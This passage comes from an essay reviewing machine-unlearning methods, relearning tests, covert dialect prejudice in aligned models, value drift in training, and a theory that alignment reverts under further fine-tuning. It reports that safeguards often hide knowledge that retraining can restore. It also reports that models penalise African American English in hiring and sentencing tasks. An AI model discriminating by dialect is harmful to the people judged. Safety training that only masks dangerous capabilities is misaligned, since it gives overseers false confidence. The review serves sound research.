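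A developer could instead sort the data by date, much as *TiMoE* trains separate modules on two-year slices of text. Dropping a module would come close to exact unlearning of the text from those two years, but it would remove everything else written then along with the superseded norms. Splitting the data also weakens a language model, since each module learns from only a fraction of the text.

### Pushing material out of a trained model

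For large models, researchers mostly use approximate methods, which fine-tune the finished model. Ordinary training lowers the loss, so the simplest method raises it on the forget set. That alone tends to damage everything else the model can do, so a method called gradient difference adds a term that holds the loss down on a sample of other text:

L(θ) = −L_F(θ) + α · L_R(θ)

L_F is the loss on the text to forget, L_R is the loss on the text to keep, and α sets the balance between them. The first term has no lower limit, because the loss on a passage grows without bound as its probability approaches zero. Training can therefore always improve the objective by making the passage even less probable. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, used a close variant of this method to make Zephyr, a model with 7 billion weights, forget biology. Zephyr's perplexity on ordinary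 web text rose from 7.9 to about 2 billion, although the method penalised drift from the original model.

Ruiqi Zhang, Licong Lin and colleagues proposed a gentler objective in 2024, called negative preference optimization. It borrows from preference training but uses only rejected answers:

L(θ) = (2/β) · log(1 + (p_θ(y|x) / p₀(y|x))^β)

Here p₀ is the probability the original model gave to the unwanted text y after the prompt x, p_θ is the probability the model gives it now, and β is a setting. The ratio p_θ/p₀ starts at 1. As it falls, the loss approaches zero and training pushes the probability down less strongly. With β = 1, once a text is a hundred times less likely than it was originally, the push is about 2% as strong as it would be if training simply raised the ordinary training loss on that text.

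Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, works inside the model instead of on its output. It picks a layer and minimises

‖h_θ(x_F) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h_θ(x_R) − h₀(x_R)‖²

where h_θ is the vector the layer produces, h₀ is the vector it produced in the original model, u is a fixed random direction and c is a scale. When the model reads text on the forgotten subject (x_F), its later layers receive something close to noise. On other text (x_R), they receive nearly what they did before.

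Deprecated functions in programming are fairly close to superseded norms. The maintainers of a code library mark an old function as deprecated and name its replacement, as when `torch.linalg.norm` replaced `torch.norm`. Code that uses the old function stays online, and models learn from it. In *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) took 145 pairs of old and replacement functions from eight Python libraries and tried eight unlearning methods on three small coding models. They counted a case only if the model wrote the old function in at least one of five attempts before unlearning.

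Gradient difference gave the best overall balance, strongly reducing use of the old functions with comparatively little harm to the models' other coding. Negative preference optimization protected other abilities better but reduced use of the old functions less. Functions deprecated after a model's knowledge cutoff were considerably harder to unlearn than those deprecated before it, likely because the training data already contained traces of the earlier deprecations, such as warnings and examples of the replacement. A newly overruled precedent would be in the same position as a newly deprecated function.

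Liu and colleagues did not require the model to write the replacement, because a programmer can often solve the problem another way. That is reasonable for code but inadequate for law, where a client who asks about sales tax needs the current rule. Their main measures cover what the models write and what the methods cost, so a method could score well by suppressing what a model learned without removing it. They also found that gradient difference changed the models' internals comparatively little, which fits suppression at least as well as removal.

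### Testing whether knowledge has gone

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) set a stricter standard. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If a model has truly lost that fact, its weights should be no different from what they would have been had the right answer been 1949. In symbols,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, U(θ) stands for the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

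Nobody can compute this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it with a relearning test. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn a set of facts, such as the years of major twentieth-century events, and divided the facts at random into five groups. They then retrained the model on four groups and tested it on the fifth. Knowing the year of one event does not reveal the year of another, so a recovered answer had to come from something the weights still held. The result is a ratio:

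recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

The methods they tested were gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method when unlearning reduced the model's accuracy elsewhere by no more than 5%. Most of the supposedly removed information was therefore still in the model. Even a stronger version of RMU, which ruined the model's other knowledge, left the facts recoverable.

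In one experiment, however, two unlearning methods came close to removing the information. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on random birthdays they had invented, then made it unlearn them using either gradient difference or training on wrong answers. After retraining, accuracy stayed below 35% with both methods, compared with 31.2% for a model that had never seen the birthdays and was given the same retraining. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts superficially and that this makes them easier to erase. They tested only one such dataset, but the result is a reason not to judge an unlearning method by how well it removes something researchers have just added. It may also mean that a rule a developer taught by fine-tuning is easier to remove than one a model absorbed from millions of web pages.

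A low recovery rate can't prove that a method removed the facts. If the method hid each fact in a different place, retraining on some facts might not uncover the others.

A month later, Doshi and Stickland found that retraining a model on unrelated data can restore the knowledge it had unlearned. RMU had cut Llama 3's accuracy on biology questions from 69.6% to 13.6%, and further training on general web text brought it back to 69.5%. Training a model on an accounting firm's own files could therefore be enough to undo this kind of unlearning.

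These results are from 2024, on models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Later researchers confirmed that fine-tuning a finished model mostly hides knowledge. They also made more careful comparisons, because a model may relearn something quickly just because it has good general features. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) compares image classifiers that had unlearned one category with classifiers retrained without it. Several unlearning methods left the category easy to recover, but only some of them left it easier to recover than in the retrained classifier. Without that comparison, a tester would have concluded that the other methods also left knowledge behind, when they might not have.

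Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Unseen Threat* that an unlearned classifier can meet the formal ε and δ condition and still disagree with a retrained one on slightly altered inputs. For more than 7% of the forgotten images in a standard set of small photographs, unlearned models still recognised altered versions that retrained models did not.

### Distilling into a fresh model

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* why good behaviour is weak evidence of unlearning. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. Then they trained the first model to copy the second's output until the two were almost indistinguishable. Judged by its behaviour, the first model had forgotten Korean. But when they trained both models on Korean text, the first relearned the language far faster than the second learned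 it.

They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to copy the same English-only model. It then learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. Its output had matched the bilingual model's, so the difference in learning speed must have come from the weights each started with.

That suggested a remedy to Lee and colleagues, who first suppressed Korean in the bilingual model with an ordinary unlearning method, then trained a new model to imitate the result, a process called distillation. The new model learned the behavior the first one still showed, but little of the suppressed Korean. In some tests, Korean was nearly as hard to restore in the new model as in one trained on data with the Korean filtered out. The method also worked for removing multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

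Training a fresh model is expensive, so they also tried damaging the old one and repairing it:

θ_new = (1 − α) · θ_suppressed + α · β · N

N is random noise, β sets its size, and α sets how much of the old model is kept. The damaged model then learns from the suppressed one. More damage made the model more resistant to relearning but required more training to repair. At its strongest setting, the method matched retraining on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% of the computing and needing labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

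Those results come from tiny models, with about 100 million weights. On Gemma-2-2B, a real pretrained model, the method again slowed relearning, but the model's score on a test of general knowledge fell by 4.88%, and some rival methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think they repaired that model with too little text.

### Keeping the material out of pretraining

Filtering material out of the training data avoids the need to suppress it in the model later. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after filtering out text related to biological threats. Their stronger filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A more selective filter added less than 1% to the computation used in training. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

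The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, whereas protections added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text also did not restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid the main alternative method.

Filtering by document is crude, since a harmless article may contain one relevant paragraph. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. An unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as their largest token-filtered model, which had 1.8 billion weights, with about 1/7,000 of the computing. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Undoing the token filtering took 13 times as many tokens of medical text as undoing RMU.

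*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined document filtering with active suppression during pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi removed the most medical 20% of the corpus and trained on the rest. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, they took one step that raised the loss on some of the removed documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical research text each model needed before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives that number as a multiple of the number for document filtering alone.

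| Weights in the model | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.3 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| 224 million | 1.5 | 1.4 | 4.1 |
| 521 million | 1.5 | 1.4 | 13.5 |
| 1.03 billion | 2.2 | 1.5 | 20.4 |

The advantage of suppression grew with model size, which is encouraging, but every method eventually failed. The largest model lasted only 2.09 million tokens with suppression, about 0.01% of the text it had trained on, and 0.10 million with filtering alone.

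The figure of 0.10 million tokens is hard to reconcile with the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. The models differ in size and subject, and the studies used different endpoints. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when a model could predict medical prose, which it may do largely by learning vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues asked exam questions that depend on particular facts. Neither number applies directly to a legal rule, which is a particular fact that also shapes much ordinary prose.

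### How far this carries over to norms

O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering training data works for knowledge that is precise and comes from a small share of documents, but not for propensities, such as a tendency to write abusive text, which need no precise knowledge. Other researchers had found that models trained on text filtered for toxicity were sometimes easier to prompt into writing toxic text than models trained on unfiltered text.

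A legal holding is hard to filter out because a model does not learn it only from a small share of documents with a recognisable vocabulary, even though on this account its precision should make it the easier kind of norm to remove. A developer who wanted a model without the *Quill* rule would have to decide whether the forget set includes a 2005 news story about a retailer that closed a warehouse to avoid collecting tax, or the source code of an old checkout program. Yoon and colleagues illustrate the same difficulty with the fact that Paris is the capital of France, which a model could also learn from a sentence placing the Eiffel Tower in the French capital. For an attitude such as disapproval of interracial marriage, the forget set would have to cover every story that takes the attitude for granted.

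The opinion in *Wayfair* is a harder case because it restates the old rule in order to reject it. Including the opinion in the forget set makes the model lose the new rule along with the old one. If the opinion is left out of the forget set, a model retrained on the remaining data can still learn from it what *Quill* held. An unlearning method could then meet the strict definition of success, by matching the retrained model perfectly, without removing the old rule.

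Targeting individual words has limited benefit. "A state may not make a seller with no physical presence collect tax" differs from the current rule mainly in the word "not" and in the missing sales threshold. Raising the loss on the whole sentence also makes the model worse at writing about sellers with no physical presence, which it must do to state the new rule. When Glarou and Jaggi suppressed medical knowledge, they saw similar damage in biology, the field closest to medicine. In their smallest model, restricting suppression to medical words reduced the damage to biology but also made the medical knowledge easier to restore.

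Rathi and Radford's filtered models had a related weakness. They could tell medical text from other text almost as well as an unfiltered model, but were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease. Recognizing medical text is enough for a model that only has to decline medical questions, but a tax adviser needs a model that can tell apart two rules within one small area of tax law.

The relearning test also needs some adjustment. Deeb and Roger used facts that can't be inferred from one another, but the applications of a norm can be. A model retrained on three examples of the *Quill* rule could infer a fourth even if it had retained nothing of the rule. The retraining material would therefore have to leave out the rule's applications as well as the rule itself.

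Timing is a further obstacle, because the most durable methods act before or during pretraining, but courts overrule precedents afterwards. A developer who wanted a model without *Humphrey's Executor* after June 29, 2026 would have to train a new one, or spend perhaps 60–80% as much on distillation. Developers seem unlikely to do either for one rule about dismissing commissioners.

Distillation may still be the most promising of these methods for law, because a new model learns from its teacher's outputs. Suppose the teacher applies *Wayfair* to current sales and correctly explains that *Quill* protected remote sellers until 2018. A student trained to imitate it should learn to do both, and might not inherit any hidden tendency to treat *Quill* as current. *Quill* would then lose its authority in the student without being erased. This remains a guess, because Lee and colleagues tested whole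 languages and kinds of arithmetic, and a student that knows the old rule as history could probably learn to apply it again fairly quickly.

### Unlearning as annulment

Ideal unlearning closely resembles annulment, which cancels a norm as if it had never held. Annulment also cancels the norm's consequences, except those with independent support. Yoon and colleagues apply much the same test to skills. If a model learned to reason about mathematics from data its developer had no right to use, then after unlearning it may keep that skill only if a model trained on the remaining data would also have it.

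True unlearning goes further than annulment in that it leaves no earlier version of the model to consult, unless the developer kept a copy of the old weights. A legal system that annuls a rule still keeps the earlier versions of its law.

For most overruled or amended law, forgetting the old rule entirely would be a serious loss. German police once needed a judge's order for a drunk-driving blood test, and a model that had forgotten this rule would wrongly approve a test done without such an order in March 2017. Several models that had cited China's Civil Code for events that older statutes governed did better when reminded about dates, but a reminder could not help a model that had forgotten those statutes altogether.

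A developer could put the old law in a separate collection and supply it when needed. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer questions about the missing material when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. This is a weakness when the missing material is dangerous, though they note that a company could use it to give trusted users access. For law it would be useful, because the model could still read an old rule but would have none from training to fall back on. But something has to prompt the search, and a model trained without any mention of the requirement for a judge's order is unlikely to look for it when a user describes a traffic stop in March 2017.

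Old prejudices seem better candidates for erasure, because no one's rights today depend on what white Americans thought of interracial marriage in 1955. But a model still needs some knowledge of that attitude to explain an advice column from that year or recognize the same assumption in a letter written last week. Unlearning should remove the model's tendency to adopt the attitude, but filtering has been least effective at removing such tendencies.

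## Whether fine-tuning removes old values or hides them

Developers mostly use fine-tuning and preference training to counter old prejudices in a model. They rarely filter the prejudices out of the training data or apply unlearning methods afterwards. After fine-tuning and preference training, a model usually rejects a racial stereotype when a user asks about it directly. This doesn't show whether the training removed the prejudice or only taught the model which questions call for a rejection.

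A tester can check whether fine-tuning removed an old value or hid it by asking for the same judgment through a different cue, preferably one that the training didn't cover. Suppose a model rates job applicants fairly when the application states that they are Black, but rates them lower when only their way of writing suggests it. The training has then changed how the model responds to a statement of race but left much of the old judgment in place. Researchers can also inspect the model's internal activity to see whether it still computes the old association before it gives an acceptable answer. Unlike a relearning test, neither method requires retraining the model.

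### The same content in two dialects

African American English is a dialect with its own consistent grammar. For example, its speakers can use "be" for something that happens regularly, as in "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) used the dialect as a cue to race. They adapted the matched-guise technique, which sociolinguists have used since 1960. In its original form, people listen to recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers' character.

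Hofmann and colleagues gave language models written text instead. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English, and put both versions into prompts such as "A person who says [text] tends to be". They then compared the probabilities that a model gave to various adjectives as the next word. For an adjective x, the comparison is

q(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ log [p(x | v(aᵢ)) / p(x | v(sᵢ))]

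where aᵢ and sᵢ are the two versions of tweet i, v is the prompt around them, and n is the number of pairs. A positive score means that the model connects the adjective more strongly with African American English. No prompt mentioned race, and the meaning was the same in both versions, so any difference had to come from the dialect. The researchers also ran the test on unrelated tweets in each dialect, because people who speak differently may also write about different things, and got similar results.

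They tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and compared the models' strongest associations to the results of surveys from 1933, 1951, 1969 and 2012 in which Americans chose adjectives for racial groups. The table gives the top five in each case.

| Who or what made the judgment | Adjectives |
|---|---|
| Americans surveyed in 1933 | lazy, ignorant, musical, religious, stupid |
| Americans surveyed in 2012 | loud, loyal, musical, religious, aggressive |
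| GPT-4, asked about African Americans | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant |
| GPT-4, given only the dialect | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

When the dialect was the only cue, the models' adjectives agreed most with those from the 1933 survey. Agreement fell with each later survey and was close to chance for 2012. The models' adjectives were even less favourable than those from 1933, which had included "musical" and "religious". When the prompts named African Americans, most of the models chose adjectives more favourable than those in any of the surveys.

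The models may have learned a prejudice that people still hold but no longer admit to, rather than preserving the attitudes of the 1930s. The surveys recorded what people would say openly about a named group, and by 2012 many Americans had learned not to voice such attitudes. Hofmann and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which people judged a Black speaker giving an alibi to be more criminal and less trustworthy when the speaker used African American English. In that case, the old norm is no longer publicly accepted but is still in use, and recent text would teach it to a model as well as old text does.

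### Simulated hiring and trials

The researchers next asked the models to match the writers of the tweets with 84 occupations. The models were less likely to match writers of African American English with jobs in general. The jobs they linked least with the dialect, such as psychologist, professor and economist, mostly require a university degree, while those they linked most with it included cook, soldier and guard. The strength of the link accounted for about 19% of the variation in the jobs' prestige.

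In a simulated trial for an unspecified crime, the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant. The models convicted 68.7% of the defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. In a second experiment, the prompt stated that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, and the models chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of the first group and 22.8% of the second. These results show that dialect affects the models' decisions as well as the adjectives they choose. They can't be used to predict how often a system in actual use would treat someone unfairly, because the averages include models as weak as GPT-2 and a real court would have more evidence than one tweet.

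### What human feedback changed

GPT-3.5 was trained with human feedback, unlike its predecessor, GPT-3. Hofmann and colleagues rated the adjectives each model produced on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the prompt named African Americans, the average rose from −0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. When the prompt contained only African American English, without naming the group, the average went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could easily be due to chance. GPT-3.5's top adjectives included "brilliant" and "passionate" for the named group, and "lazy" and "aggressive" for the dialect.

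Larger models showed more prejudice against African American English, even though they predicted the dialect better and showed less prejudice when a prompt named African Americans.

Hofmann and colleagues attribute the difference to what developers know to look for. Most people recognise an openly racist sentence, so developers filter such sentences out of the training data and human raters mark them down, but nobody was checking how models judged people by their dialect. That explanation is plausible, though the comparison is between two commercial models released years apart, which may differ in more than human feedback. Later researchers have made a better comparison by testing one model before and after training on human feedback.

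### Newer models

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models in early 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models answered yes-or-no questions about 35 short texts, each written in both dialects. When a person's introduction was in African American English, all 19 models were less likely to call the person hireable, by an average of 30.5 percentage points. Sixteen also rated the person as less intelligent.

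The gaps were even larger for having a professional tone (77 points) and being an educated speaker (69 points). These two results are weaker evidence of prejudice, because a model might be reporting how the text would sound to most employers. The hiring result is harder to excuse this way, because both versions of each introduction gave the same information about the person.

A second experiment changed only the first name in 211 short biographies, and the hiring result reversed. All 19 models rated people with Black names as more hireable than people with white names, by an average of 3.1 points, although human employers in field experiments have called back fewer applicants with minority names. Törnberg suspects that developers overcorrected the kind of bias that auditors check most often. The bias in other judgments kept its old direction. Eighteen models rated people with Black names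 as less self-disciplined, by an average of 6 points.

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets as Hofmann and colleagues. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 to score each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. When the models scored one tweet at a time, they favoured standard English on nearly every trait, but mostly by small or moderate amounts. When they saw both tweets in a pair together, the gaps generally grew, by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3. A recruiter who uses a model to rank applicants against each other would also be asking it for side-by-side comparisons.

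Hofmann and colleagues found that models became more favourable when race was explicit. In Kondapally and colleagues' side-by-side test, however, stating which tweet was in which dialect made two of the three models more biased. These results may conflict less than they seem to, because Kondapally and colleagues named the dialect, while Hofmann and colleagues named African Americans. A model trained to speak well of a group could still be biased against the group's dialect.

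Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, found bias in the same direction when ten open-weight models judged people as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates. The effects were much smaller than those Törnberg found. On average, negative adjectives were roughly 17% more probable after a sentence in African American English than after the same sentence in standard English. The newer studies confirm the prejudice in models released up to 2025, but their estimates of its size differ, and the size depends heavily on the question.

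### Word associations in models that pass bias tests

Psychologists have long tried to measure attitudes that people don't report. In the Implicit Association Test, a person sorts words or faces into categories by pressing one of two keys. Many people, including people who sincerely support equality, respond faster when Black faces or names share a key with unpleasant words than when they share one with pleasant words.

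A language model has no comparable reaction time, so Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, used the model's choices instead. A prompt gave a list of words and told the model to write one of two labels, such as "girl" or "boy", after each. The score is

bias = N(a, A) / [N(a, A) + N(a, B)] + N(b, B) / [N(b, A) + N(b, B)] − 1

where a and b are the labels, A and B are the sets of words that the stereotype connects with each, and N(a, A) is the number of words from A that the model gave the label a. The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no bias. In one test, GPT-4 labelled seven school subjects "girl", five of them from the arts and humanities, and seven "boy", five of them from the sciences. Its score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43.

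GPT-4 had done very well on the usual bias tests. When a question gave too little information to blame either of two people, it correctly replied 98% of the time that it couldn't tell. But when it had to pair each of 16 words with "black" or "white", it paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant ones with "black". Across eight models from 2023 and 2024, Bai and colleagues found biased associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.

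They also tested decisions by having GPT-4 write short profiles of a Black and a white job candidate, then recommend which of them should apply for an executive post and which for a secretarial one. It tended to recommend the white candidate for the executive post. It was less biased when it considered one person at a time, and Kondapally and colleagues later found the same pattern with dialects.

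Bai and colleagues found that a one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. But they measured this with both tasks in one prompt, so the model's word pairings were still in its context when it made the decision and may have influenced it.

### Inside a model before and after alignment

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, compared the base version of Llama 3 70B with the aligned version, which Meta had fine-tuned and preference-trained to act as an assistant. Both versions share the same pretraining, so comparing them isolates the effect of the later training better than comparing GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 does.

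Alignment made the model much less likely to agree with stereotypes when asked directly, but more likely to express them in word pairings. The base model agreed with statements that linked "black" to bad qualities, guilt or weapons 49.6% of the time, and the aligned model did so 8.1% of the time. When the models had to pair words, the base model made the stereotyped pairing 64.1% of the time and the aligned model 91.4%. An unbiased model would score 50%.

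To find out why, the researchers looked inside the smaller Llama 3 8B with a technique called activation patching. They recorded the vector that the model computed for "black" or "white" during the pairing task. They then inserted it into a different prompt, which asked whether a blanked-out word referred to race or color, and measured how the answer changed:

r = ΔP(color) − ΔP(race)

Here ΔP is the change in an answer's probability, averaged over the model's layers. A positive r means the vector carried more of the idea of color, and a negative r means it carried more of the idea of race.

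| Words in the pairing task | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" with no context | −0.022 | 0.188 |
| "Black" and "white", described as colors | −0.022 | 0.189 |
| Names such as DeShawn and Jake | −0.038 | −0.345 |

The base model kept both the racial and the color meanings of words like "black". The aligned model treated these words as colors when they appeared alone, although it recognized race clearly when the prompt used names. Sun and colleagues conclude that the aligned model's safeguards depend on recognizing race. If the model processes "black" as a color, nothing triggers the safeguards and the old association determines the answer.

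The researchers tested this by making the model more aware of race. Replacing its vectors for "black" and "white" with vectors from a prompt about race cut the stereotyped pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%. Fine-tuning on 431 examples that treated the words as racial terms cut them to 42.4%. The fine-tuning worked best in the model's early layers, and it also reduced agreement with open stereotypes.

The model became less biased when the researchers strengthened the concept of race, which is the opposite of unlearning it. This suggests that the original alignment had bypassed the association rather than deleted it. The smaller model is an imperfect example of successful alignment, though, since it had agreed with 61.1% of the open stereotypes before the extra training. Abdullah and Orji describe broader evidence from Himelstein and colleagues, who studied ten models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen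 families. Himelstein's team could separate strongly biased preferences in a model's inner layers before it produced any output, and found that alignment suppressed their expression without removing them.

### A value or a correlation in language

Many of these results may show only that a model trained to predict text has learned which words tend to occur together, and an association between two words may not amount to an attitude towards anyone. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that much simpler programs, which only record how words are distributed in ordinary text, reproduce the patterns people show on the Implicit Association Test. Psychologists also disagree about what that test measures in people, and its scores are only weakly related to the attitudes people report.

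The word "black" is an especially poor test of attitudes to race, because English uses it for bad things in phrases such as "black mark" that have nothing to do with people. When Sun and colleagues used names instead, the aligned model made the stereotyped pairing 38.5% of the time, less often than an unbiased model would. Much of the 91.4% could therefore come from idioms about color. Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased whenever a reader could plausibly take it as racial, which is a reasonable standard for judging harm to readers but a loose one for deciding what a model has retained.

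Dialect avoids the problem of color words, but the shifts it produces may not all reflect stereotypes. Abdullah and Orji found that after a sentence in African American English, both "dirty" and "clean" became more probable for a roommate, and after Nigerian Pidgin, "loud" and "quiet" rose by almost the same amount. A consistent stereotype would raise one word in each pair and lower the other. The models were also worse at predicting text in the two dialects they penalised, so unfamiliar text may cause part of the effect by disturbing the models' predictions in general. Replacing the dialects with trivial differences, such as whether a person likes red or blue, produced only modestly smaller shifts.

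But unfamiliarity can't explain everything. A neighbour who used African American English was described as "shady", and one who used Nigerian Pidgin as "foreign". Hofmann and colleagues found that each of eight grammatical features of African American English evoked the stereotypes by itself, and that texts with more of these features evoked them more strongly. They also tested for a bias against dialects in general and against any departure from standard English, and found that neither explained the results.

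The association's effect on what a model does matters more than whether we call it a value. Bai and colleagues don't necessarily want a model with no implicit bias, because such a model might be unable to detect stereotypes. A completion of "A person who says this tends to be" can't show whether a model only knows about a prejudice or is also disposed to act on it, because a writer could finish the sentence with or without that disposition. A hiring recommendation is better evidence. If the prejudice had lost its authority, the model could still list the adjectives of 1933, but its recommendation wouldn't depend on the person's dialect. The recommendations of the models that Törnberg tested did depend on dialect.

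### Which stage of training sets a stance

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed openly expressed values through training to find out when they change. They used 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", and saved copies of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at intervals. Each copy answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that an answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. A model's value on topic T is the average

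v_θ(T)ₛ = E[p(s | x, y, T)]

over questions x and answers y, where s is one of the three stances. The drift is the difference in v between the start and the end of a stage of training. Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications and agreed with 92%.

The first stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and it changed stances greatly and quickly. When Llama 3 3B trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, with nearly all of the rise in the first tenth of training. When the same model trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions, it shifted towards supporting immigration by 0.15. These shifts matched the datasets' leanings, as about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. The datasets'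 makers wanted to teach models to follow instructions, so the change in values was unintended.

Bhatia and colleagues then applied three preference-training methods using two popular datasets. The table shows how much the probability of a supportive answer changed with the UltraFeedback dataset.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
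| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

They describe the drift as "minimal to no", which fits most of these numbers but not the last row, where two methods moved the model at least about half as far as WildChat had moved it on immigration. Preference training usually changed stances less than fine-tuning did, but it still changed some of them.

The reason lies in the data. Direct preference optimization (DPO), for example, minimises

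L(θ) = −log σ(β log [p_θ(y₊|x) / p₀(y₊|x)] − β log [p_θ(y₋|x) / p₀(y₋|x)])

where y₊ is the preferred answer, y₋ the rejected one, p₀ the probability before this stage, β a setting, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The model learns only from the contrast between the two answers. In the popular datasets both answers usually take the same stance and differ in length, tone or style, so the contrast contains little information about values.

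To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one answer that supported a position and one that opposed it. DPO now had a large effect, raising Llama 3 3B's support for immigration by 0.53 when the supportive answers were preferred. When the opposing answers were preferred, the model moved only part of the way toward opposition, because fine-tuning had left it unlikely to oppose immigration. SimPO, which stops widening the preferred answer's lead once it reaches a set margin, raised support by 0.15. PPO changed almost nothing, because it penalizes moving away from the fine-tuned model. With a smaller penalty, the model moved further.

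These experiments measured only models' answers to direct questions, so when a model shifts from support to neutrality, fine-tuning could have either removed the old value or suppressed it. The experiments suggest why human feedback did not change dialect prejudice. Raters compare answers for helpfulness and open offensiveness, and probably almost never see two answers that differ only in how they treat a speaker of African American English.

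Kondapally and colleagues supplied that contrast directly by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions of a tweet the score it had originally given the standard one. When the model scored tweets separately, the bias shrank for about half of the 12 traits but grew for others, including intelligence and aggression. When it compared the versions side by side, the bias shrank for four traits and grew for eight. So even training aimed at this prejudice only partly worked, and it worked less well on a task the training had not included.

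### Distinguished but never overruled

The Supreme Court distinguished the *Myers* precedent in 1935 but never overruled it, so Chief Justice Roberts could still draw on it 91 years later when he overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

Preference training seems to treat an old prejudice in much the same way. The model learns to make an exception for prompts that name a race, but the old association still affects its answers to other prompts. Törnberg's hiring results show how narrow the exception can be. A name that suggested an applicant was Black slightly improved the applicant's chances, while a dialect that suggested the same thing sharply reduced them. If training had overruled the prejudice, the result for dialect would have changed too.

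A court that distinguishes a precedent has to explain where the precedent stops applying, so lawyers can argue about whether it covers a new case. No developer decided that models should treat names, but not grammar, as signs of race. That distinction probably reflects what raters and auditors happened to check, and the only way to find out which cues matter is to test them one by one. An auditor who had tested the 19 models on hiring using only names would have concluded that they favoured Black applicants.

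## Whether old values return when training continues

If training has hidden a prejudice rather than removed it, further training could bring it back. Most models do get further training, because developers add skills such as programming and customers fine-tune models on their own files. The new data usually has nothing to do with the prejudice. Researchers disagree about whether this ordinary training returns a model to what it learned in pretraining.

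### The model as a compressor

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that old values do return when training continues, and calls this tendency elasticity. Alignment here means training a model to behave as its developers intend. The argument starts from data compression. A program that predicts text well can also store it in little space, by giving short codes to likely tokens and long codes to unlikely ones. A token with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so one with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. The total for a text is the training loss in different units, so training a model is equivalent to improving a compressor. A model of limited size can't compress everything equally well, and it saves the most space by fitting the largest dataset.

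Their theorem concerns a large dataset D₁ (the pretraining corpus), a small one D₂ (the fine-tuning data) and a still smaller one D₃ (the further training). Let k = |D₁|/|D₂|, which is far above 1, and l = |D₃|/|D₂|, which is far below 1. If γ₁ and γ₂ measure how the model compresses the first two datasets, then

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl)

where Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". As the further training grows, the model's fit to the fine-tuning data changes about k times as fast as its fit to the pretraining corpus.

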